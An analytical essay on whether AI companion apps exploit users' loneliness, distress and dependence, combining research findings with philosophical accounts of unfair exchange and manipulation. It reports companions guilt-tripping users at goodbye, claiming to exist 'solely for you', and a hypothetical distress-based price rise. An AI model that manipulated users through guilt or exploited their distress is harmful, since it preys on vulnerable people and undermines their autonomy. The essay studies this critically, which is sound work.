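# When AI systems exploit users' emotions, suggestibility and dependence

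## Inferred emotion, suggestibility and dependence as sources of power over users

An AI companion is a conversational system that a company offers, or a person uses, as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples, and many people use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT in the same way. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 adults chosen to match the UK census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

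People tell AI systems a great deal. From what a user writes, a system can estimate whether she is sad or anxious, and from her past reactions, what moves her. Over months she may come to rely on it for comfort. Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) points out that all of these bring in more when people stay longer. Revenue, time spent and data are designer goals, meaning aims of the company that builds or runs the system, and they may differ from what the user wants from the conversation.

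Personalised influence is any attempt to use information about a person to change what they believe, feel or do. A doctor who words a diagnosis gently for an anxious patient is doing this, and few people would object. People disagree about when such influence becomes exploitation.

### Persuasion, coercion, manipulation and exploitation

Suppose a man wants to borrow his sister's car. If he explains that his own is at the garage and he has a hospital appointment, he is using rational persuasion, because he gives her reasons to weigh. If he threatens to smash her windows unless she agrees, he is using coercion. If he sulks for a week, or tells her tearfully that she never cared about him, most people would call it manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips and emotional blackmail among its everyday examples. Manipulation differs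 from both rational persuasion and coercion, and it works through hidden means, trickery or pressure, though philosophers disagree about which of these defines it.

Exploitation concerns what one person gains from another and whether the gain is fair, whereas the other three words describe how one person influences another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. One example is a tow-truck driver who triples his price for a motorist stranded at night. John Locke gave a similar example in the seventeenth century, in which a seller charges the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100. Locke thought the sale unjust, even though the seller tells no lie and makes no threat, and the captain understands the price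 and is better off with the anchor than without it.

Exploitation can occur without manipulation, and manipulation can occur without exploitation. A daughter who nags and guilt-trips her father into seeing a doctor manipulates him but takes no unfair advantage of him. Using someone's weakness is not always unfair either, since nobody blames a chess player for attacking a hole in the opponent's defence. Whether an act is exploitation therefore depends largely on what "unfair" means, and theories of exploitation differ on this.

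Vulnerability is a condition that makes a person easier to harm or to influence against her own interests. The law usually treats it as a fixed status, such as being a child. In *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, DiPaola and Calo argue that this misses most vulnerability. They imagine an adult man who turns to alcohol after a trauma. He belongs to no protected group, but for a while he is easy to exploit. On their account, everyone is vulnerable at some time, and a designer can make people vulnerable as well as find those who already are.

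### Three asymmetries between company and user

An AI system can estimate how a user feels even if she has never disclosed the feeling, and she cannot see the estimate. Interactive systems used to rely on questionnaires and self-reports, but newer ones, as *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) describes, infer emotions, motivations and even personality traits automatically.

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) formalizes an agent that serves the same person over many sessions. The system builds a model *S* of user *u* from the information it has retained. When she makes a request *q*, the system selects or computes from *S* the information *C* relevant to it, then produces an output *o* with probability *p*(*o* | *q*, *C*). She sees only *o*, though she may be able to guess at *C* from the agent's choices.

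Companies could let users see and change what a chatbot infers about them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a working prototype that displayed a chatbot's internal model of its user and let people control it. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a "Latent Mirror" that would let people ask what a system has inferred about them, including the emotional cues it has picked up, and alter it. The paper presents this as a step beyond current user modelling, so ordinary users don't yet have such a tool. Two friends each form impressions that the other can't see, whereas a companion's user learns very little about the company by talking to its product.

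**Knowledge of what works.** Suggestibility is how readily a person accepts and acts on suggestions. It varies between people and with a person's mood, tiredness and trust. Some sales techniques require no knowledge of the individual. For example, a price of $9.99 looks lower than $10 to almost everybody. But DiPaola and Calo worry that firms can use data to find an individual customer's particular weaknesses. Companies can also learn what works on people in general through engagement optimisation, which means training or tuning a system so that users stay longer, come back more often or rate its replies more highly.

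A user's state at a given moment may matter more here than their personality. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) built 5,001 psychological profiles of 1,667 Reddit users, each measured in several contexts. Differences within the same person across contexts accounted for 74% of the variation, and differences between people for 26%. The profiles did not measure suggestibility, but if it varies in the same way, a seller gains more from knowing when to ask than from knowing whom to ask. However, the language models that Harry and colleagues tested responded in much the same way whatever the user's state. DiPaola and Calo also caution that technology companies have a commercial interest in overstating their hold over consumers. How well current systems can read and use a person's state is an empirical question, and for now the asymmetry is partly potential.

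A user may come to need an AI system, but the company doesn't need any particular user, since it would lose only one account if that person left. Attachment can be harmless, but emotional dependence is reliance on a system for comfort or closeness that is hard to reduce and crowds out other parts of life. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a participant who was sad to be venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else".

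*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) describes three positions: the user, the AI and the provider. The user confides in the AI, but the provider decides how the AI behaves and can rewrite or withdraw it from a position where the user cannot address anyone. In February 2023 Luka, the company that runs Replika, removed erotic roleplay from the app, and users came back to companions they described as "cold" and "distant". DiPaola and Calo report that distress was so widespread that the company posted information about suicide prevention. Luka later restored the feature for people who had started using the app before that February. Its power over users was limited because it needed them as a group, and it gave way when many of them protested together, but no single user had that kind of influence.

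In conversation, an AI companion can appear to need the user. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. When one man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another participant thought her companion might need company more than she did. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classed as probably written by teenagers. They found guilt, obligation and grief among people who were well aware that the AI was artificial, so this awareness does not seem to give much protection.

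### How the asymmetries reinforce one another

In principle, these advantages reinforce each other. The more a user discloses, the better the system can estimate her feelings and tailor its replies to her. Tailored replies deepen her reliance on the system, which leads her to disclose more. A Replika user in Chen and Hiniker's study described this process: "the more time I spent with her, the more she learned from me". The user grew more affectionate towards the app as it adapted to her. Participants also reported that their companions kept ending turns with a follow-up question, so disclosure was partly prompted by the companions.

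The evidence supports some links in this loop better than others. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start disclosed more to them at the end, even after adjusting for earlier disclosure (standardised coefficient 0.28), which fits the step from reliance to disclosure. The study found no evidence for the link from disclosure back to reliance, since early disclosure predicted neither more intensive use a year later (−0.03) nor more use for companionship (0.08, not statistically significant). The results are inconclusive on both links because 63% of the sample was lost and there was no random assignment.

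Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make versions that sought a relationship with the user to a greater or lesser degree. They randomly assigned 2,028 participants to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the relationship-avoiding versions, the relationship-seeking ones raised sadness at parting by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and reliance and comfort with disclosure by 2 to 3 points each. After one week, people assigned to personal and emotional topics were 4 points more comfortable disclosing than those assigned to politics, and by the fourth week the gap was 9 points.

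Some participants got a model that could draw on their earlier chats, but this made surprisingly little difference to most outcomes. They did notice the feature, rating the model's memory at 84 out of 100, against 33 for the other participants. Warmer models also seemed more personalised, even to people whose model had no memory. This counts against the claim that better-fitted replies lead to deeper reliance, or at least suggests that a warm manner can produce much of the effect one would have credited to tailoring. The trial did not test a system tuned to find a person's weak points and sell to her, so a stronger effect remains possible. On present evidence, though, the company's power seems to rest more on the user's reliance than on detailed knowledge of her mind.

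### A lonely user says goodnight

One case will run through the arguments that follow. A woman who lives alone has talked to an AI companion most evenings for several months, using the free version. Tonight she writes that she has had a bad day and has nobody else to tell. The system estimates that she is lonely and distressed. They talk for a while, and then she says goodnight. The system does one of four things:

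- (a) It comforts her and lets her go.
- (b) It offers her a paid tier, with voice calls, at the usual price of ten dollars a month.
- (c) It offers her the same tier at fifteen dollars, because it estimates that she is distressed. She does not learn that other people pay ten.
- (d) It tells her that it will be hurt if she leaves.

The woman, the evening and the estimate are the same each time. The case leaves open whether somebody at the company planned the reply or it emerged from training.

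Replies like (a) and (d) occur in practice. De Freitas and colleagues had a language model pose as a user on six companion apps, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies used at least one tactic that the researchers coded as emotional manipulation, including lines such as "I exist solely for you". The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. Since the conversations were new and very short, an app evidently doesn't need a long history with a user to produce a reply of type (d). Variant (b) is ordinary business practice. DiPaola and Calo describe a Replika subscription at $60 a year that included voice calls. They also imagine a company that offers erotic chat as a premium service late at night, when users are most susceptible. Variant (c) is an invented example that adapts Locke's captain to a chat.

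### Where the positions divide

There are four competing views on which of these replies, if any, exploit her. On the unfair-exchange view, it depends on how the terms she gets compare with the terms she ought to get. On the manipulation view, it depends on how the reply influences her, and whether it does so through a weakness in her decision-making. A third view is that the wrong lies in abusing her dependence and trust, so the months before this evening matter as much as the reply itself. Finally, defenders of personalised influence hold that most of it is legitimate and that critics overrate its force, as some philosophers have long said of critics of advertising.

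They disagree on three questions. The first is whether systems can detect emotional states and suggestibility well enough to make use of them. If they cannot, variant (c) is a worry about the future. The second is whether a system can exploit anyone when nobody at the company intends it. This matters most for (d), a reply that training might produce without any person choosing it. The third is when attachment to an AI system becomes harmful dependence. Until that point, a woman who likes talking to her AI companion in the evening may simply be doing something she enjoys.

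## Exploitation as an unfair exchange

People have argued about fair and unfair deals since at least Aristotle, and the unfair-exchange view applies that argument to AI companies and their users. On this view, a company exploits a user when it uses an advantage over her to get terms that are unfair to her. Fairness here depends on what each side gives and gets, so charm, secrecy and pressure matter only if they change the terms.

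The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off, from mutually beneficial exploitation, in which both sides gain. A con artist who empties a pensioner's bank account exploits him harmfully, and the wrong is easy to explain because fraud is wrong anyway. It is harder to explain what is wrong when a man with water to spare meets a hiker lost in the desert and charges her $1,000 for a bottle. She is right to pay, since otherwise she would die of thirst, and both of them gain. Yet most people think he has taken unfair advantage of her.

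The American philosopher Alan Wertheimer spent much of his career studying how a deal can wrong someone it helps. In the 2013 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation, he and Matt Zwolinski describe a hardware shop that raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 during a blizzard. A customer who badly needs the shovel is better off paying $30 than going home without one. Her complaint is that she is $15 worse off than if the shop had charged its normal price, which it could easily have done.

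A customer's need is not enough to make a deal exploitative. A surgeon who saves a patient's life for a reasonable fee exploits nobody, even though the patient could hardly refuse. A customer also doesn't have to be poor to be exploited, since a shopkeeper can overcharge someone much richer than himself. So whether a company exploits a lonely user by earning money from her depends on what she pays and what she ought to pay, and it is difficult to work out what she ought to pay.

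### Why an equal split gives the wrong answer

One natural idea is that an exchange is fair when both sides gain equally. Suppose a man would sell his old television for anything above $50, and his neighbour would pay up to $100 for it. The sale creates a surplus of $50, the difference between what the television is worth to each of them. At a price of $75, each gains $25. The same measure seems to explain what is wrong with some badly paid jobs. If a worker produces $10 worth of goods an hour, could just survive on $2, and accepts $3 because nobody else is hiring, the employer takes $7 of an $8 surplus.

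The hiker's case shows the problem with measuring exploitation by who gets more of the surplus. Say she values her life at $1 million and the bottle is worth almost nothing to the seller. If he charges $1,000, she keeps 99.9% of the surplus, so by this measure she is exploiting him. To split the surplus equally, he would have to charge her about $500,000. The more desperate she is, the larger the surplus, and the more he can charge her while still counting as fair.

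Wertheimer and Zwolinski point out that the victim of exploitation often gains more from the deal than the exploiter does. The exploiter's power comes from this difference. The shopkeeper can refuse the sale because one unsold shovel matters little to him, while the customer needs the shovel too much to refuse.

Bargaining theory has a related problem. John Nash proposed in 1950 that rational bargainers will settle where the product of their gains is largest. If one person would sell a phone for as little as $100 and another would pay up to $200, they settle at $150, assuming that each values every extra dollar equally (each gains $50, and 50 × 50 is larger than the product at any other price). Now suppose the seller is a traveller whose hotel room has just been robbed. With more time she could get $1,000 for the phone, and she would accept $100 only because she needs cash tonight. Nash's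 solution takes that minimum as given, so the $150 price reflects her bad luck.

Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder tie fairness to basic needs instead. They think someone who deals with a needy person should make sure that person's needs are met, and should not treat those needs as a chance for profit. This is a somewhat persuasive objection to sweatshops, but it fits subscriptions less well, because a user who can easily afford an inflated price is still overcharged. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point with the example of a rich man who buys another rich man's yacht for too little.

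### Locke's captain and Wertheimer's market

Another approach is to ask what the buyer would have paid if she had not been in trouble. John Locke suggested something like this in his short essay "Venditio", which includes the example of the ship's captain who needs an anchor. Guzmán and Munger (2013) go through the essay's examples one by one in *Euvoluntariness and just market exchange*.

In one of them, a merchant sends two ships of corn from Danzig. He sells one cargo for 20 shillings a bushel at Dunkirk, where there is nearly a famine, and the other for 5 shillings a bushel at Ostend, twenty miles away. Locke thought this fair as long as the merchant charged everyone in Dunkirk the same. If the merchant sold below the local price, others would buy his corn and resell it at the full rate. And if merchants could never earn more where corn was scarce, they would stop taking the risk of bringing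 it. The captain's case is different because the high price comes from one man's emergency rather than a general shortage.

Scholars disagree about Locke's exact rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he compared the captain's price with the going rate for anchors. Guzmán and Munger read him as saying that the price in the nearest port is irrelevant. On their reading, a master who sells his spare anchor at sea may charge for the risk of sailing on without it, but he may not ask more from a ship in distress than he would from any other ship. They call this a "fictitious negotiation", in which the stronger party bargains as though the weaker one were not desperate.

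Guzmán and Munger also think Locke went too far. In another of his examples, the owner of a horse values it at £40, and a stranger who urgently needs it would pay £70. Locke held that the owner must sell for £40, leaving the whole £30 surplus to the stranger. That rule would forbid most ordinary haggling. Guzmán and Munger suggest instead that the highest fair price falls as the buyer gets more desperate, and drops to the seller's own valuation only in extreme cases.

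In *Exploitation* (1996), Wertheimer argued that the fair price of a good is what it would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side is under undue pressure or lacks information the other has. Locke had instead imagined a different buyer. *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* (Richard, 2021) explains Wertheimer's idea with his example of a driver stuck in a snowstorm. A rescuer would tow the driver for as little as 50 coins, and he would pay up to 100. If she is the only rescuer around, she can charge him the full 100. If a second rescuer arrives, they undercut each other until the price reaches 50, the lowest either will accept. The driver still has no real choice about being towed, but neither rescuer can use his predicament to raise the price.

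For the hiker, the test gives roughly the normal price of water plus the cost of carrying it into the desert, which seems right. Wertheimer and Zwolinski themselves call the test "promising but not unproblematic", and it has attracted several objections.

In *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, Kuyumcuoğlu cites Sample's complaint that Wertheimer never explains why the market price should count as the fair one. Competition stops one side from dictating terms, but it doesn't ensure that everybody gets what they deserve. People who have little to sell can earn very low wages in a competitive labour market. Richard makes a related point about sweatshops. If their workers already receive the competitive wage, Wertheimer's account implies that nobody is exploiting them, which many people find hard to accept.

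The two conditions on the market also cause problems. Knowing more than the other party isn't always unfair, since professors are paid to teach what their students don't know. Pressure isn't always unfair either. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and the seller does her no wrong, but a man who demands $100,000 to pull someone out of the sea surely does wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the degree of the pressure and its source both matter, but then we need a view about justice before we can say what the fair market would look like.

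These are serious objections to the test as a general theory of fair prices, but they are weaker when a company sets prices by a user's mood. A professor sells his knowledge to the student, who leaves with it. The company uses its estimate of the user's distress to work out how much more she will pay, rather than selling her the estimate, and she would be better off if it knew less.

### A subscription priced by distress

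Suppose that voice calls with an AI companion cost $4 per subscriber per month to run, and that they would sell for $8 in a competitive market, with the other $4 going towards the cost of building the service. A user would pay at most $10 for a month of calls when she is calm, but up to $30 when she is distressed. One evening the company detects that she is distressed and offers her the subscription for $28, which she accepts.

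| | At $8 | At $28 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's gain over its running cost | $4 | $24 |
| User's gain if the calls are worth $30 to her | $22 | $2 |
| User's gain if the calls are worth $10 to her | $2 | −$18 |

If the $30 valuation counts, both sides gain from the deal at $28, as in the hiker's case. If the $10 valuation counts, she loses $18 and the exploitation is harmful. Either way, she pays $20 more than the competitive price, so the deal is unfair by Wertheimer's test.

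The equal-split rule does depend on the valuation. It gives a fair price of $7 when she is calm and $17 when she is distressed, so it would entitle the company to an extra $10 because of her distress. Locke's rule, on Guzmán and Munger's strict reading, gives $4, which would leave nothing towards the cost of building the service. A looser version would let the company charge the price she pays when calm, which can't be more than $10. None of these figures is close to $28.

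Still, we need to know which valuation is right to tell whether the company merely overcharged the user or left her worse off than if she had never seen the offer. The right valuation could be $30. Aspirin is worth more to someone with a headache, and the hiker was not confused about the value of water. If talking to a familiar voice really does comfort the user tonight, her distress has raised the value of the calls. But distress can also distort her judgement, so that she overestimates how much the calls will help or forgets that she will probably feel different in the morning. In that case, the $30 valuation is a mistake, and she would agree a week later.

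The length of the subscription is another reason not to value it at $30, since she is buying a month of calls and won't be distressed for all of it. Suppose the calls would be worth $30 if every evening were like this one, and $10 if every evening were calm. That is $1 for a bad evening and about 33 cents for a calm one. With three bad evenings in a thirty-day month, the subscription is worth $12 to her, and at $28 she loses $16. She would need 27 bad evenings out of 30 to break even. A company that sold her a single call on a bad evening could make a better argument for using her valuation at that moment.

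The company probably couldn't defend the price the way Locke defended the corn merchant. Corn was scarce in Dunkirk, and the high price paid merchants to bring more. One person's bad evening doesn't make voice calls scarce, and the company can supply her for the same $4 as anybody else. The estimate of her mood lets the company pick her out. Without it, the company would have to choose between a high price and a large market, because it would lose all its calm customers if it charged everyone $28.

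A different defence is that the company didn't have to offer her anything. It relies on what philosophers call the non-worseness claim, which holds that if someone has a right not to deal with you at all, then a deal that you both agree to, that benefits you both and that harms nobody else cannot be morally worse than no deal. Wertheimer rejected the claim in his 1996 book. But according to a review of *Rethinking the Ethics of Clinical Research* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he later came to doubt that any sound argument could show that such a deal is morally worse than a refusal to deal.

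The non-worseness claim applies only if the $30 valuation is correct, because the user loses by the deal if the calls are worth only $10 to her. If they are worth $30, a company that charges her $28 has at least done more for her than one that offers no calls. But she would complain that she paid $28 rather than the normal price of $8. The company would still make $4 at the normal price, so it has good reason to sell to her at $8 if it can't get $28. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about a rescuer with no competitors, who may well offer a reasonable price once an exorbitant one is forbidden. The non-worseness claim is more persuasive when a lower price would drive the seller away, as Locke feared with his merchants.

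### Individual users and users as a group

The Stanford Encyclopedia calls exploitation within a particular exchange, such as one between a company and a user, transactional. It contrasts this with structural exploitation, in which the rules and institutions that govern people's dealings with each other unfairly favour one group. Karl Marx thought that capitalism exploited workers in this way, whatever any particular employer intended.

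Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, apply this distinction to companies that use AI to gather people's data and shape their behaviour, mainly through advertising, recommendations and news feeds. On their definition, one party to an apparently voluntary agreement exploits the other when it intentionally takes advantage of a relevant and significant asymmetry in knowledge, power or resources to offer terms that the other accepts but would never accept if the two were more evenly placed. This definition does not refer to a market price. Philosophers dispute whether exploitation has to be intentional.

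Benn and Lazar mostly don't think that companies exploit each user by taking her data in return for a search engine or a social network, except in cases of outright deceit. They argue that the data comes from her use of a service the company built, so she can't claim it as hers alone. One person's data is also worth almost nothing by itself, because predictive models are trained on data from huge numbers of people. And a free service is open to people with little money.

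Benn and Lazar compare two art collectors. The first buys a masterpiece for next to nothing from an owner who has no idea what it is worth, which is exploitation. The second buys pieces of a priceless jigsaw puzzle from millions of people, many of whom have duplicates, and then spends a lot of money and ingenuity putting it together. Benn and Lazar think data companies resemble the second collector, who doesn't so obviously exploit any of the sellers.

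Together, though, users supplied all the data, and combining it makes a large surplus possible. Benn and Lazar divide this surplus into wealth, knowledge and power, and argue that users as a group get too little of all three. Technology companies make fortunes from the data, while users mainly get access to the services. The companies also control what anyone can learn from the data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, location records could have helped governments understand how the virus spread, but executives at Apple and Google decided on what terms governments could have them. Companies that nobody elected also end up with the power to steer whole populations.

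Users agreed to all this separately. Benn and Lazar believe that if people could bargain together, they would demand a larger share and more control. In their view, bargaining together is harder because personalisation shows everyone a different version of the internet, and because companies encourage people to think of data as a matter of individual choice.

### Does the argument about data apply to emotional leverage?

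Benn and Lazar's reasons for clearing companies of exploiting individuals concern data, and most of them don't hold when a company uses a person's feelings to set the price she pays.

They distinguish the data that trains a predictive model from the data that a company uses to target a particular person. One user's contribution to training is negligible. But in the subscription example, knowing that she is distressed tonight is worth $20 to the company, and the company collects all of it from her. This puts her much closer to the owner of the masterpiece than to someone with a spare jigsaw piece. Producing the data jointly with the user might give the company some claim to use what it has learned, but the extra $20 was her money. The investment argument is weaker here too, since the competitive price of $8 already includes a contribution to the cost of building the service. A surcharge for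 distress also doesn't make the service available to people who can't afford it.

Their definition of exploitation fits the example well, with one complication. If the user knew that other people paid $8, she might refuse to pay $28. But if this companion has months of her conversations in its memory, she might not want to start again with another. Then she would pay the $28 knowing it was too much, just as Locke's captain would. Giving her the missing information would therefore not make the two sides even. One also has to imagine that she has another companion she likes equally well, and then she would certainly refuse. So the relevant asymmetry includes her reliance on the product as well as her not knowing what others pay.

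When the company wants her time rather than her money, the comparison with data is closer, because ten more minutes of one person's attention may earn the company only pennies. But the definition doesn't require a large gain. The test is whether she would have accepted the terms on an equal footing, and she can lose much more from ten minutes at midnight than the company gains.

Benn and Lazar briefly discuss targeting depressed people with products tailored to their depression. They treat this as possible manipulation rather than exploitation, and as an extreme case. Calling it extreme was reasonable for the adverts and feeds they were writing about in 2021. It is less unusual for a company that runs an AI companion to know that a user is depressed, because people use these products to talk about how they feel.

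Their structural argument does carry over. A company could learn from conversations with thousands of lonely people how to comfort them, or how to keep them talking, and at present the company decides which to pursue and who may see the results. But Replika users' protest over the feature they lost partly succeeded, so companion users may be easier to organise than Benn and Lazar's account suggests, at least when they all lose the same thing on the same day. A surcharge that each user sees alone, while upset, would give them much less to organise around.

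The structural complaint can't replace the individual one, however. A company could share its profits and research generously with its users and still overcharge one of them on a bad night, or it could overcharge nobody and still keep too much of the collective surplus. A better division of that surplus would give the woman in the running case a say in the rules, but it wouldn't refund what she overpaid.

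### Verdicts on the four replies

When the companion comforts her and lets her go (a), there is no exploitation on the unfair-exchange view. She gets an evening's conversation free, and the company gets some data, which Benn and Lazar would regard as a fair return from any single user.

The offer of voice calls at the usual ten dollars (b) is also acceptable, provided that ten dollars is close to the competitive price. Her loneliness doesn't make such a price unfair, just as a patient's illness doesn't make it unfair for a surgeon to charge a normal fee. But the usual price may not be competitive, because a company can raise it for all its regular users if they feel unable to leave. One way to check is to compare it with the price for new customers, who have no history with the companion and can easily go elsewhere. Ten dollars may also be a fair price for calls that she will never use and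 would not have bought the next morning. If selling them to her at that moment is wrong, the wrong lies in how the company got her to agree rather than in the price.

The fifteen-dollar offer (c) is the clearest case of exploitation. If ten dollars is the fair price, she pays five dollars too much because she is distressed. This is wrong by Locke's rule and Wertheimer's test, and also by Benn and Lazar's definition, at least if the company intends it. The same is true if the company lists the subscription at fifteen dollars and gives everyone else five dollars off. A small overcharge is a less serious wrong than a ruinous one, but a company that overcharged a hundred thousand users this way every month, because they were distressed, would take half a million dollars a month from them.

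The unfair-exchange view is hard to apply to the last reply, in which the companion tells her it will be hurt if she leaves (d), because no money changes hands. One could still try to describe an exchange in which she gives up more of her evening for more conversation. The wellness app Flourish offers a rough market comparison, since it did not use the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded in other apps. If people can get companionship without guilt from one product, a product that adds guilt offers worse terms. Those terms would still be unfair if every app used guilt, because Wertheimer's hypothetical market excludes undue pressure.

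But this seems a strange way to explain what is wrong. Wertheimer's lecture slides for the US National Institutes of Health include the example of a psychotherapist who proposes sex to a patient infatuated with him. Most people would call that exploitation, and nobody thinks a fairer price would fix it. Richard makes a similar point about a marriage in which the husband relies unfairly on his wife's unpaid work. He says that her love makes the exploitation possible, that more competition would not fix it, and that describing her situation in market terms may be a category mistake. The same is probably true of a woman who stays up late because she doesn't want to hurt her companion's feelings.

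## Exploitation as manipulation of weaknesses in decision-making

If a salesman calls on a widower the evening after his wife's funeral and sells him a sound insurance policy at the normal price, which he can afford, many people would still think the salesman took advantage of him. The salesman picked a moment when the widower couldn't think clearly. The manipulation view starts from this reaction and holds that a company exploits a user when it gets her agreement by using a weakness in how she makes decisions, even if the price is fair. On this view, an AI companion that guilts a woman into staying up late can be exploitative even though she pays nothing.

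### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) developed an influential version of this view in *Online Manipulation*. In their example, a car dealer may persuade her sales team to work late by offering overtime pay, or coerce them by threatening to fire them. Either way, they can see what she is doing and explain afterwards why they stayed. A manipulator, by contrast, influences people in a way that they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Susser and colleagues say that manipulated people feel "played", whereas coerced people feel "used".

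Susser and colleagues put a lot of weight on secrecy when deciding what counts as manipulation, as two examples show. In the first, a man who shouldn't drink has friends who parade fine martinis in front of him. He knows what they are doing, so if he gives in, he has chosen badly but nobody has manipulated him. In the second, his friends want him to stay sober, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. He decides not to drink, unaware that they planned this. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even though he agrees that he shouldn't drink.

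For Susser and colleagues, the only strict requirement for manipulation is that the influence is hidden, though online manipulation usually also exploits a weakness and targets particular people. Manipulators usually hide their influence by exploiting a weakness, because people often don't notice how a bias or a mood affects their choices. Targeting makes the influence more effective and so more worrying.

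In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook denied using this information to target adverts. Susser and colleagues think that doing so would be manipulative "beyond any doubt", since few teenagers would know why they were seeing a particular advert at that moment. The researchers are more lenient towards Uber, which urged drivers to keep working with messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" A driver can see what such a message is for. But the researchers would worry about manipulation if Uber secretly timed the messages to the days when a driver's bills were due.

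Nobody understands everything that affects their choices, so there has to be some limit on what counts as hidden. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on reasonable assumptions, and a smoker can guess roughly why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers. The user of a companion app also makes assumptions, for example that everyone pays the price she sees on her screen.

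On their account, the main harm is to autonomy, a person's capacity to make her own choices for reasons she accepts as her own. Suppose a company times a subscription offer for the hour when a lonely woman will find it hardest to refuse. She doesn't know about the timing and can't allow for it, so she deliberates less competently. If she later explains why she subscribed, she will leave out part of the true explanation, so the decision is also less authentically hers. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser and colleagues argue that this harm occurs even when the target ends up better off. Someone whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight, for example, would be pleased but also confused about what had happened to him. They accept that a large enough benefit can outweigh the harm, as when only manipulation will save a life.

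The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy has much to do with what makes manipulation wrong. She argues that manipulators normally leave their targets to make the choice, and that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, since romance involves a good deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one reply, that a person with false information is less able to get what she wants even if she still does the choosing. The comparison with romance also seems weak when the manipulator is a company, because two people who are courting both know roughly what is going on and can each try to charm the other, while a user has no similar way to influence the company.

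### Three families of definition

Many philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in March 2026, Robert Noggle sorts definitions of manipulation into three rough families, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure.

Some accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Susser and colleagues' account belongs with these, since an influence that nobody notices escapes conscious reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as well as people imagine. But very little influence bypasses reason completely, and the target of a guilt trip may think about it at length. If the definition covers every non-rational influence instead, then someone who dresses up for a job interview is manipulating the interviewer. Massimo Renzo has argued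 more recently that manipulators use their targets' reasoning, interfering with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons so that her own thinking serves their ends.

**Trickery.** A liar gives someone a false belief, and on this account a manipulator may also give her a faulty desire or emotion. Noggle proposed ideals for these attitudes in 1996. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make her fall short of these ideals. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago gives Othello false beliefs about his wife and stirs up a jealousy that nothing she has done justifies. Someone who guilt-trips a friend makes her feel guilty when she has done nothing wrong, or much guiltier than she should.

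Philosophers who hold this kind of view disagree about whose standards determine whether an emotion is faulty. Noggle (1996) uses the manipulator's own standards, so a salesman who sincerely believes that burglars are everywhere doesn't manipulate the customers he frightens. Others say that the emotion must actually be faulty. The difference matters for companies, which may sincerely believe that their product is good for lonely people.

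**Pressure.** In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an example from medicine. A doctor makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it, but she agrees in order to stay on good terms with him. The doctor tells no lies, and she could refuse, though it would be awkward. Most defenders of the pressure account claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation, since Iago manipulates Othello with hardly any pressure.

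In a 2025 book, Noggle suggests that trickery and pressure both work by inducing mistakes, which would explain why we call both manipulation. Simply defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure leaves that unclear. A trick produces a mistaken attitude, such as a false belief or an unfitting emotion. Pressure produces a mistaken choice, in which the person acts against her better judgement. A father who thinks his daughter is too young for a phone, but buys her one after three weeks of nagging, makes this second kind of mistake.

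But a father might sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. The nagging has then worked even though he made no mistake, which is a difficulty for Noggle's theory. People also often experience manipulation as a violation, and "she caused me to make a mistake" seems too mild a description of that. Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks that no strict definition will cover every case and that manipulation shades into ordinary influence.

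### Guilt trips and nagging

Manipulation does not have to be hidden. When a daughter nags her father for a phone, he knows that she is trying to influence him, how she is doing it and what she wants. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) note in *Online manipulation* that a person can also be fully aware of a guilt trip while feeling the guilt and acting on it. They add that people complain about manipulative adverts while looking at them, a complaint that would make no sense if manipulation had to be hidden.

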